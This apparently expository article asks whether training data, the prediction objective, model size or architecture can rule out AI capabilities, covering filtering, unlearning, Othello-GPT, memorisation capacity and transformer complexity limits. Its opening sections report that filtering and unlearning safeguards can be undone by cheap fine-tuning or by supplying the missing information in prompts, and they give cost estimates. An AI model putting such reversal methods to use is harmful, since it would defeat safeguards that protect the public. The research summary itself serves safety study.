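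Newer studies have mostly confirmed that filtering lasts longer. Shilov and colleagues compared it with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the chosen topic. After RMU, 50 steps of fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology restored normal performance on biology text. A strictly filtered model and the model with a deleted part each needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as an RMU model, but filtering whole documents gave only a 1.5-fold advantage. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking, another way of suppressing knowledge after training, wore off quickly even with fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

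The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topic. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the number used in the original training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost about $50, and that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the data may be the real obstacle, and say the datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

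Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest filtered protein model's ability to predict viral sequences at an estimated cost of $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to restore and needed more retraining relative to their original training, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that larger language models needed proportionally less. So it is unclear whether scale would make filtering harder or easier to reverse in a frontier model. Roland and colleagues tested their modules against only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they expect a larger effort to restore some of what they removed.

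Supplying the missing information in the prompt is easier still. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and paired each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking made them fail, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues didn't test further training or supplying information in the prompt.

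O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This is a fair point about factual questions, but it is less reassuring if the model can do something with the information that the person cannot, such as adapt a published method to the equipment at hand. In a later LessWrong forum post, O'Brien worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and predicted that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

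### Missing facts and missing skills

In some cases, the training data can prove that a model lacks a capability without anyone running the model. A model whose training ended before a lottery draw cannot know the winning numbers. It might guess them, but no prompt will improve its odds unless the prompt contains information about the draw. The same is true of any arbitrary fact that leaves no trace in the data, such as a randomly chosen password. The proof stops applying once someone gives the model the fact or a tool that can look it up.

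Most of the facts that developers want to remove leave traces in many documents, and some can be inferred. Filtering can still keep a model from learning them, and tests can give good evidence that it has. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, but badly for tendencies such as producing toxic language, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Their evidence that the models lacked the filtered knowledge came from asking the models questions. Before that, they could reasonably expect the knowledge to be missing because they knew what they had filtered out, but they had no error rate for that expectation.

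General skills are harder to remove because so much of the corpus contributes to them. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model on children's stories after removing all those classed under the topic "A Deadline or Time Limit". It predicted stories about deadlines as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through its training. Predicting a story about a deadline takes mostly the same skills as predicting any other story.

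Their cybersecurity module raises the same problem. It learned from research papers on security, and without it the model was worse at predicting such papers. But the rest of the network had trained on a large collection of ordinary code, and the experiment did not test whether a much larger model built this way could find a flaw in a program. A model can fail to recognise the technical name of a flaw and still notice that a program reads past the end of a list. Similarly, removing Lisp leaves all the other programming languages, and a good programmer who has never used Lisp can learn it from a manual.

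Rathi and Radford recognise that their classifier looks for text containing medical knowledge, while the text that most improves a model's performance at a task need not mention the task. In principle, a developer could estimate how much each passage contributes to a skill and remove the passages that contribute most, which Rathi and Radford propose as future work. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

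Nobody has shown that filtering training data can keep a model from learning a general skill, such as finding software flaws or planning an experiment, while the model remains good at related work. The model that comes closest to lacking such a skill because of its data is talkie, whose training data excludes everything written after 1930. A company that wants to sell a programming assistant cannot exclude all of that text.

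## Does learning to predict text limit a model to imitating it?

Even when the training text covers a subject, some might argue that the training objective limits what a model can do. Pretraining adjusts a network to predict text that people wrote, so perhaps it can only learn to write what those people would have written. A model that had seen only weak players' chess games would then play weak chess. Others argue almost the opposite, that predicting text well enough requires understanding whatever the text is about.

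### What the objective rewards

At each point in the training text, the model incurs a penalty of −log q(x), where x is the token that actually comes next and q(x) is the probability the model gave it. Suppose that in a given context the process that produces the text continues with token x with probability p(x). The expected penalty, or loss, is:

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x) splits this into two parts:

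L = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a reader who knows the exact probabilities. It doesn't depend on the model. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss the model incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. It can't be negative, because ln u ≤ u − 1 for any positive number u. Setting u = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over p gives −D ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) = 0, with equality only when q and p agree on every token. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text.

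For example, suppose that 60% of the players in a collection of chess games open with the king's pawn and 40% with the queen's pawn. The entropy of the opening move is 0.97 bits. A model that gives each opening 50% has an expected loss of 1 bit. One that gives the king's pawn 90% has an expected loss of 1.42 bits, because it gives the more popular move too much probability.

Training a network to predict text can reward it for learning the process that produced the text. Suppose the text is a long list of correct sums, each adding two three-digit numbers. There are 810,000 possible pairs, so a network that had memorised 10,000 of them could answer only about 1% of new ones from memory. If it spread its probability evenly over the possible totals for the rest, from 200 to 1,998, its loss would be 10.8 bits per answer. A network that could add would have almost no loss. However, a method that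 works only for three-digit numbers has the same loss on this list as one that works for numbers of any length.

A chess record lists moves but not positions, and whether a bishop can reach a given square may depend on many earlier moves. A network that tracks the pieces assigns less probability to illegal moves, which lowers its loss. If the record also gives the players' ratings, the network can lower its loss further by predicting good moves from strong players and typical blunders from weak ones.

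### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a strong version of this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". For human writing, that reality includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. Sutskever therefore disputed the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance. He argued that a network that understood ordinary people well enough might be able to extrapolate, if asked, to what a person of much greater insight would do, even if no such person exists.

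The loss formula supports only part of this. Understanding existing people helps a network predict what they wrote, but extrapolating correctly to an imaginary genius does not reduce its loss on any text in the corpus. Whether a network could extrapolate this way depends on how it generalises.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues, without relying on this extrapolation, that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. A web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Anyone can write such a page by choosing primes and multiplying them, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. Similarly, a scientist writes the results section of a paper after doing the experiment, whereas a predictor would have to foresee the results. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake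 a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person.

These examples show that the training objective can keep rewarding improvement beyond the ability of the people who wrote the text. They do not show that a network will improve that far, and Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers. When a text gives a product before its prime factors, the product determines the primes except for their order. Almost all the loss on the primes is therefore divergence, which a better predictor could in principle remove, but perhaps no feasible amount of training would produce that predictor. Some readers objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is harder than being a human, because being human is not a task with a fixed standard. One defender replied that the argument needs only the weaker claim that training keeps rewarding greater ability beyond the human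 level.

A model can also outplay the people it learned from without understanding the game better than they do. Suppose in certain chess positions each of many players finds the best move 40% of the time and chooses each of six inferior moves 10% of the time. A model that matched these players perfectly would also choose the best move 40% of the time. But the user can lower the temperature, T, which in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. At T = 0.25, the model would play the best move about 98% of the time.

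This works because the players make different mistakes. If 60% of them made the same mistake and 40% found the best move, the model would find the best move only about 16% of the time at the same temperature. So a model that has learned only to imitate weak players might play better or worse than they do, depending on how their errors are distributed and how someone runs the model.

### Why perfect prediction would not be omniscience

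A model with no divergence would model the text perfectly, but not necessarily the world. If a prompt begins "The cause of Alzheimer's disease is", a typical continuation might say that scientists do not fully understand it. A perfect predictor would write something similar, even if its weights contained enough information to work out the cause. Adding that the passage comes from a medical textbook published in 2060 might not help, because most existing text that fits this description is fiction.

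It may also be impossible to infer from a text how it was produced. Several accounts of an author's reasoning might fit everything the author published, and a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability among them. A network in pretraining can't run an experiment to decide between them, as a scientist could, because it is trained only on the text it is given. In the extreme case of a corpus of random digits, even matching their distribution perfectly would give the network no useful ability.

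These are good reasons to reject the idea that better prediction must eventually lead to knowledge of everything, but weaker reasons to think that a model lacks a particular ability. In the Alzheimer's example, the model fails to give the answer because the answer is an unlikely continuation, and a different prompt or further training might get the model to give it. Later training can also change what the model is rewarded for, as reinforcement learning does when it rewards correct answers.

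### What networks have learned from prediction

Researchers can use board games to test whether a network has learned about the process behind a text, because they can compute the true position after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave the model only the name of the square where each disc was placed, without the rules or a picture of the board.

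On games outside the training set, the move the model rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether the model had memorised sequences of moves, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that began with one of the four opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%. A version trained on four-fifths of about 140,000 games between human players, with the rest held back for testing, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. Those players were presumably better than random, but their games gave the network far fewer examples of the rules.

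Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network. They trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input, to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, while the same kind of probe applied to an untrained network was wrong about 26% of the time. The error rate of simpler, linear probes never fell below 20%. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up on the same network, found linear representations when it labelled discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent instead of as black or white. The first linear probes had failed partly because they were trained to classify discs by colour.

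A probe might find information that the network never uses. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal activity until the probe read one disc as a different colour, then checked whether the network predicted the legal moves for the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they scored its original predictions against the altered board. The method worked equally well for boards that legal play could never produce, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network used its representation of the board to predict moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout.

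The moves in an Othello game determine the board, but most text leaves its reader uncertain about what produced it, and a good predictor needs to keep track of that uncertainty. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using hidden Markov models, which are simple processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees a 1 should think it twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit. If another 1 follows, the reader knows that the next digit is 0.

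The reader's probabilities for the hidden states are called a belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and T^(x) is the matrix of probabilities for emitting token x while moving between states, then seeing x changes the belief to:

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1)

The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

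Different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. In the repeating example, a reader who has seen nothing and a reader who has seen "10" both give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0. If that digit is 0, the second reader knows that a 1 must follow, while the first gives a 1 only a two-thirds chance. A network that discarded the difference between these beliefs would predict that later digit less accurately.

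Shai and colleagues trained small networks on the output of such processes and tested whether a linear formula could recover the correct belief state from the network's activity. One process had three hidden states, and its possible beliefs formed a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The beliefs recovered from the network formed the same fractal. In another process, every third digit depended on the two random digits before it, and many different beliefs gave the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs in the network closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept more information than it took to predict the next token.

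These processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens, and the experiments did not test whether the networks used the beliefs. Later work has extended the result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, builds these patterns, and notes that they also occur in recurrent networks. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers several hidden processes at once, and finds that networks represent the belief about each process in a largely separate part of their activity.

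Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried a setting closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable subtly influenced its choice of words. The variable had eight possible values arranged in a ring and moved only between neighbours. A linear probe on a network with 110 million weights, trained from scratch on these documents, identified the current value 57.7% of the time. An ideal observer who knew exactly how the documents were generated would have identified it 76.2% of the time.

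A control network trained on text in which the variable could jump to any value did nearly as well, at about 52%, so most of the first network's success came from recognising each value's effect on the words rather than from learning how the variable moved. But there was some evidence that the first network had learned the ring. Jerpelea compared the average activity for the eight values with all 2,520 ways of arranging them in a circle, and the true arrangement fitted best.

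*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant result for frontier models. The researchers gave six existing open-weight language models long strings made up of two or three distinct letters, generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these hidden Markov models for the study, so the language models were unlikely to have been trained on their output. The language models' predictions had usually stopped improving much after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear probes then recovered the correct belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of one belief with that of another, the predictions generally shifted to match the new belief.

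In-context learning can therefore extend to tracking a new process's hidden state, but the ability has limits. Qwen3.5-9B's final predictions were typically only about as good as those of a rule based on the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues had also selected processes that the models could predict well, and the smallest model did worse than the others on several of them.

There is less evidence for this kind of structure in models trained on ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for it in pretrained language models and found only one group of features where both prediction tests and interventions supported the interpretation. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found a case where a probe could read the belief in a model's early layers, but replacing the activity there did not change the predictions as expected,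 so being able to read a belief at some point in a network does not always mean the network is using it there.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Networks can predict very accurately without learning the process researchers had in mind. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's law of gravitation. They turned the planets' positions into 20 billion tokens and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict them. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

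The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, so a network that had learned the law should have needed few examples. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples of simulated galaxies and got five different formulas, all wrong. One used the cosine of the cosine of a mass and omitted distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

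Vafa and colleagues also tested several kinds of network on Othello. They fine-tuned each one on small sets of games in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1. If a network generalises according to the board, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and an untrained transformer scored 0.71. The trained transformer was worse at distinguishing different boards, scoring 0.62 against 0.84 for the untrained one.

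This result is compatible with the earlier finding that Othello-GPT used its internal board to choose legal moves. A network can represent the board for one purpose without relying on that representation when it learns an unrelated task. Vafa and colleagues found that when they trained networks to reconstruct the board, the incorrect reconstructions often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks seemed to have learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all the original objective rewarded.

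The orbit experiment does not show that networks of this kind are unable to learn about forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues represented positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make long predictions more stable.

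What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. A network given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). A network given only two represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues compare the first network's approach to that of Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits, and the second's to that of Newton, who explained them. The first network made better predictions because it could average out errors over many positions.

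The networks minimised squared error in the coordinates rather than next-token loss, so the result may not carry over directly to language models. But it shows that a model with lower prediction error does not always have a deeper or more general account of the data. A network that had learned the shape of an orbit predicted it better than one that had learned the force behind it, although the force law would be more useful for a new problem, such as the path of a spacecraft firing its engine.

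### Neither conclusion follows from the objective

A low loss can sometimes establish that a model has an ability. If every move in a large set of game records is legal, a model that gives illegal moves a total probability of ε must have a divergence of at least −ln(1 − ε). An average divergence of 0.01 therefore means that the model gives illegal moves no more than about 1% probability on average. The divergence is the observed loss minus the entropy of the data. That entropy is easy to calculate for games in which each legal move is equally likely, but nobody knows it exactly for human writing.

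Even where the calculation is possible, it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, and only for text similar to the test text. Calling a model a "next-token predictor" does not give an upper bound either. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people who use the phrase to dismiss AI confuse what a system is trained to do with how it works, and that by the same standard people are predictors of their next sensory experience. The comparison with people is debatable, but the distinction is sound, since Othello-GPT was a next-token predictor and also kept track of a board.

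But a model can predict well without learning what would explain its data, as the orbit network did. Sutskever has also become more cautious about how well models generalise. In a second interview with Patel, in 2025, he suggested that inadequate generalisation might help explain why models do better on tests than in practical use.

Training text includes records of software fixes, which show faulty lines alongside their replacements. A network could predict many of the replacements by learning which expressions programmers usually change. It could also learn to work out what a program does and where it goes wrong, which would help it find flaws that nobody had described. The training objective rewards either approach to the extent that it improves predictions, so a developer who knows only the objective cannot tell how much of each the network has learned.

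## Can a model's size or architecture rule a capability out?

The training objective does not determine what a network will learn, but a developer also chooses the network's size and architecture before training begins. Any limit that follows from those choices would hold whatever the network learned, as it would with a closed output space. Such a limit could come from the network's finite capacity to store information or from the finite computation it does before producing each token.

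### How much the weights can store

A computer stores each weight, or parameter, in a fixed number of bits, often 16. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) points out that multiplying the bits per parameter by the number of parameters gives the size of the whole model. A model with 100,000 parameters of 16 bits each can't hold more than 200 kilobytes of information, however it is trained. Trained models seem to store much less than this limit.

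Measuring how much a language model stores requires facts it cannot infer from other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people with randomly chosen birth dates, universities and employers. They trained models on these biographies and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to recall them as accurately as it did. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training.

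*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used sequences of random tokens instead. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. A model that has memorised some of these sequences can predict them, so they can be compressed, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has stored. As the researchers added more sequences, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

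At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 100,000 parameters holds 360,000 bits, or 45 kilobytes. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 93,100 parameters that stored between 41 and 48 kilobytes, depending on the precision. A model with a trillion parameters would hold 450 gigabytes if the estimate extended that far, but that is a 50,000-fold extrapolation from the largest models in this experiment, which had about 20 million. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test with another family of transformers and got about 0.8 bits per parameter.

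Morris and colleagues add that training does not always find the best possible weights, so their method gives only a lower bound on capacity. The measured figures are therefore estimates of what to expect, and only the ceiling of 16 bits per parameter can strictly rule anything out.

A model can't store more information than its weights can hold, and this limit rules out some capabilities. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Storing all that text in the weights would require compressing it more than 200-fold, far beyond what any known method achieves. We can therefore be sure, without running the model, that it can't recite its whole training corpus. For the same reason, a model with 100,000 parameters can't recite a megabyte of random passwords unless the prompt contains them.

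A model's size also partly predicts how many obscure facts it knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 factual questions to open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the model's size (R² = 0.91 over 93 models), and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a computer scientist's field and one of their real works if the scientist had only 10 to 50 citations. This relationship is too loose to show that a model lacks any particular fact, and a search tool could supply the fact even if the model did lack it.

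Skills are different, because a short procedure can replace a large number of stored answers. If the sums of every pair of three-digit numbers were arbitrary, storing them would take about 8.7 million bits, or more than a megabyte. But they follow a rule, so a program of a few hundred bytes can produce them all. Most of the rules of chess also fit in a small program. David Horne's 1982 chess program, written for a home computer with one kilobyte of memory, took up 672 bytes, though it left out castling, promotion and en passant. A network would probably need more room to encode the same rules in its weights, but 45 kilobytes is more than enough.

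Developers have also become better at fitting skills into small models. Li cites an estimate that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so that a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on some standard tests. A conclusion in 2023 that small models lacked the abilities in those tests would soon have been wrong. Limited storage may even encourage general skills. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to learn reusable patterns.

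Storage hardly constrains a frontier model on any skill that people worry about. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters can hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

### What one forward pass can compute

Having room for a procedure is not enough if the network can't carry it out. Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, or close relatives of them. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes three further vectors for every position: a query q, a key k and a value v. Position i then receives a weighted average of the values:

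α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

y_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. In a language model, the sums cover only position i and those before it. The better position j's key matches position i's query, the more of j's value reaches i. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the scores for the next token.

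Each layer needs only the output of the layer before it, so a computer can process all the positions in a prompt at once. This parallelism makes it practical to train transformers on very large amounts of text. It also means the number of sequential steps a forward pass can take depends on the number of layers, regardless of the input's length. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, and a prompt of a thousand tokens passes through the same 48 as a prompt of ten.

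Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and tests whether at least k, or at most k, of them are 1. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if threshold circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for every input length n and the number of gates grows no faster than a power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers, answers in one forward pass, and uses internal numbers with on the order of log n bits, it can solve only problems in TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any real model uses.

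*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how such proofs work. The proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth, using threshold gates to average over many positions. The combined circuit for all the layers also has a fixed depth, because the number of layers is fixed.

To see what this might exclude, imagine five cups in a row, each covering a ball of a different colour. A prompt lists swaps, such as "exchange cups 2 and 4", and asks where the balls end up. Following the swaps in order takes one step per swap. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, is quicker and takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and complexity theorists generally believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can handle lists of every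 length.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports an experiment with a problem of this kind. Transformers trained to give the answer immediately were right about 20% of the time in most cases, no better than guessing among five possible answers.

### Why the theorem excludes so little

The theorem is about inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal say that it applies only when the input length n is "large enough", and that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when n is small. Real models limit their input, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Combining the swaps in pairs takes at most 18 rounds for any list that fits within this limit. A sufficiently wide layer can in principle do one round, so 48 layers would be more than enough.

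Chess shows that a limit of this kind can matter little in practice. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play on an n × n board takes time that grows exponentially with n, so no efficient program, with or without a neural network, can play perfectly on boards of every size. A computer still beat the world champion on the ordinary 8 × 8 board in 1997, because winning did not require perfect play.

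Similarly, no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program will ever read past the end of a list, but programmers regularly find such errors in real code.

Most of the exclusions also depend on unproved conjectures. Tracking the cups is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, so it lies outside TC⁰ unless the two classes are the same, and nobody has proved that they differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some power of the input length. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a major open problem to prove strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth two.

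There is at least one exception, the permanent of a matrix. To compute it, we take every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that fixed-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can't compute the permanent for matrices of every size. The proof doesn't rely on a conjecture, but it applies only if the circuits for different input sizes follow a simple common pattern, as the circuits that simulate transformers do. This limits what a transformer can compute in a single forward pass, but few people need a language model to compute permanents of large matrices in one step.

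Recent progress in mathematics has done little to provide more such proofs. In November 2026 Anthropic proved that polynomial-size circuits that only add and multiply also cannot compute the permanent. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls this a major result but says it gives no technique for dealing with the full power of computation. Conjectures can also turn out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the exponential time hypothesis did so in October.

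Proving that P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in complexity theory, would involve showing that every possible setting of a network's weights fails on certain search problems. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow doubts that anyone will prove it soon and says we have "no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do". He adds that even if P ≠ NP, neural networks might work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

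### Writing out the steps

The limit on depth also stops applying once a model can write a chain of thought, because Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output. In the cup problem, such a model can write down the arrangement after each swap, so each step requires applying only one swap to the latest arrangement, however long the list of swaps is. In the experiment with swaps, letting the transformers write out these partial results greatly improved their accuracy.

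A second paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), shows that the benefit of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the input length n. A chain whose length is proportional to log n adds little. If the length is proportional to n, a transformer can track the cups, or any other process with a fixed number of states. If the length can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

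The proof makes a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token in the chain of thought records one step of the machine, including the symbol it writes and the direction in which the head moves. The transformer has no stored copy of the tape, so it has to work out which symbol is now under the head. It adds up the past moves to find the head's position, uses attention to find the last time the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written then. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* similarly proves that with T steps, a transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates, as long as T grows no faster than a power of n.

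These constructions use somewhat idealised transformers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, for example, attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. Long chains of thought also take a lot of compute, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. A strict token limit could therefore prevent some very long computations. It would rule out little that a skilled person could do by hand, since a thousand swaps take only a thousand short entries.

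The extra computation also doesn't have to appear as text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which pass their internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly to perform more steps before producing a token. A model with access to a computer can also write a few lines of code to track the cups.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves the most general result, that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt acts as a program, which the transformer carries out by writing as many tokens as it needs. Given unlimited time and space, fixed weights therefore need not limit what a transformer can compute. But the user has to find the right program, so the result is little help to someone who wants the model to do a task they don't know how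 to do.

### What an architecture can represent and what training finds

All of these positive results show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal designed the transformer that imitates a Turing machine rather than training it on text. A frontier model has the same architecture throughout training, so the functions it can represent don't change, but at the start its weights are random and it can't write a sentence.

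Allen-Zhu and Li measured how training changes the amount of knowledge that a given architecture stores. The architecture stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after seeing each fact 100 times. When they also mixed in seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two. None of these changes affected the number of parameters, so a developer who knew only the model's size could not have detected them.

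A failure to learn can also look like a limit of the architecture. The orbit-predicting network, for example, failed to learn Newton's law partly because of how the researchers represented the planets' positions. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a central challenge for the field is relating the theorems to the behaviour of real trained models.

Suppose a developer plans to train a transformer with a trillion parameters and wants to know whether it will be able to find flaws in software. The model will have room for the relevant knowledge, and with a chain of thought it could carry out any practical procedure for checking code, so its size and architecture don't rule the ability out. They don't guarantee it either, since the untrained network has the same size and architecture. Whether the finished model can find flaws depends on the weights that training produces, which depend partly on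 how much training the developer can afford.

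## Can training compute and training loss foretell what a model will be able to do?

Developers have a better forecasting method for the amount of training than for any other part of the recipe. They measure this amount as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a transformer, this is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A developer knows this figure before training begins and can use it to forecast the finished model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. If the loss determined which tasks the model could do, a small enough amount of training compute would rule out a capability.

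### From compute to loss

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues established the first step in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly with compute, as long as the size of the model and the amount of data grew in suitable proportion:

L(C) ∝ C^−0.05

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, a fall of about 11%. Some of the paper's trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

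Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to more than 400 models that separates the effects of size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

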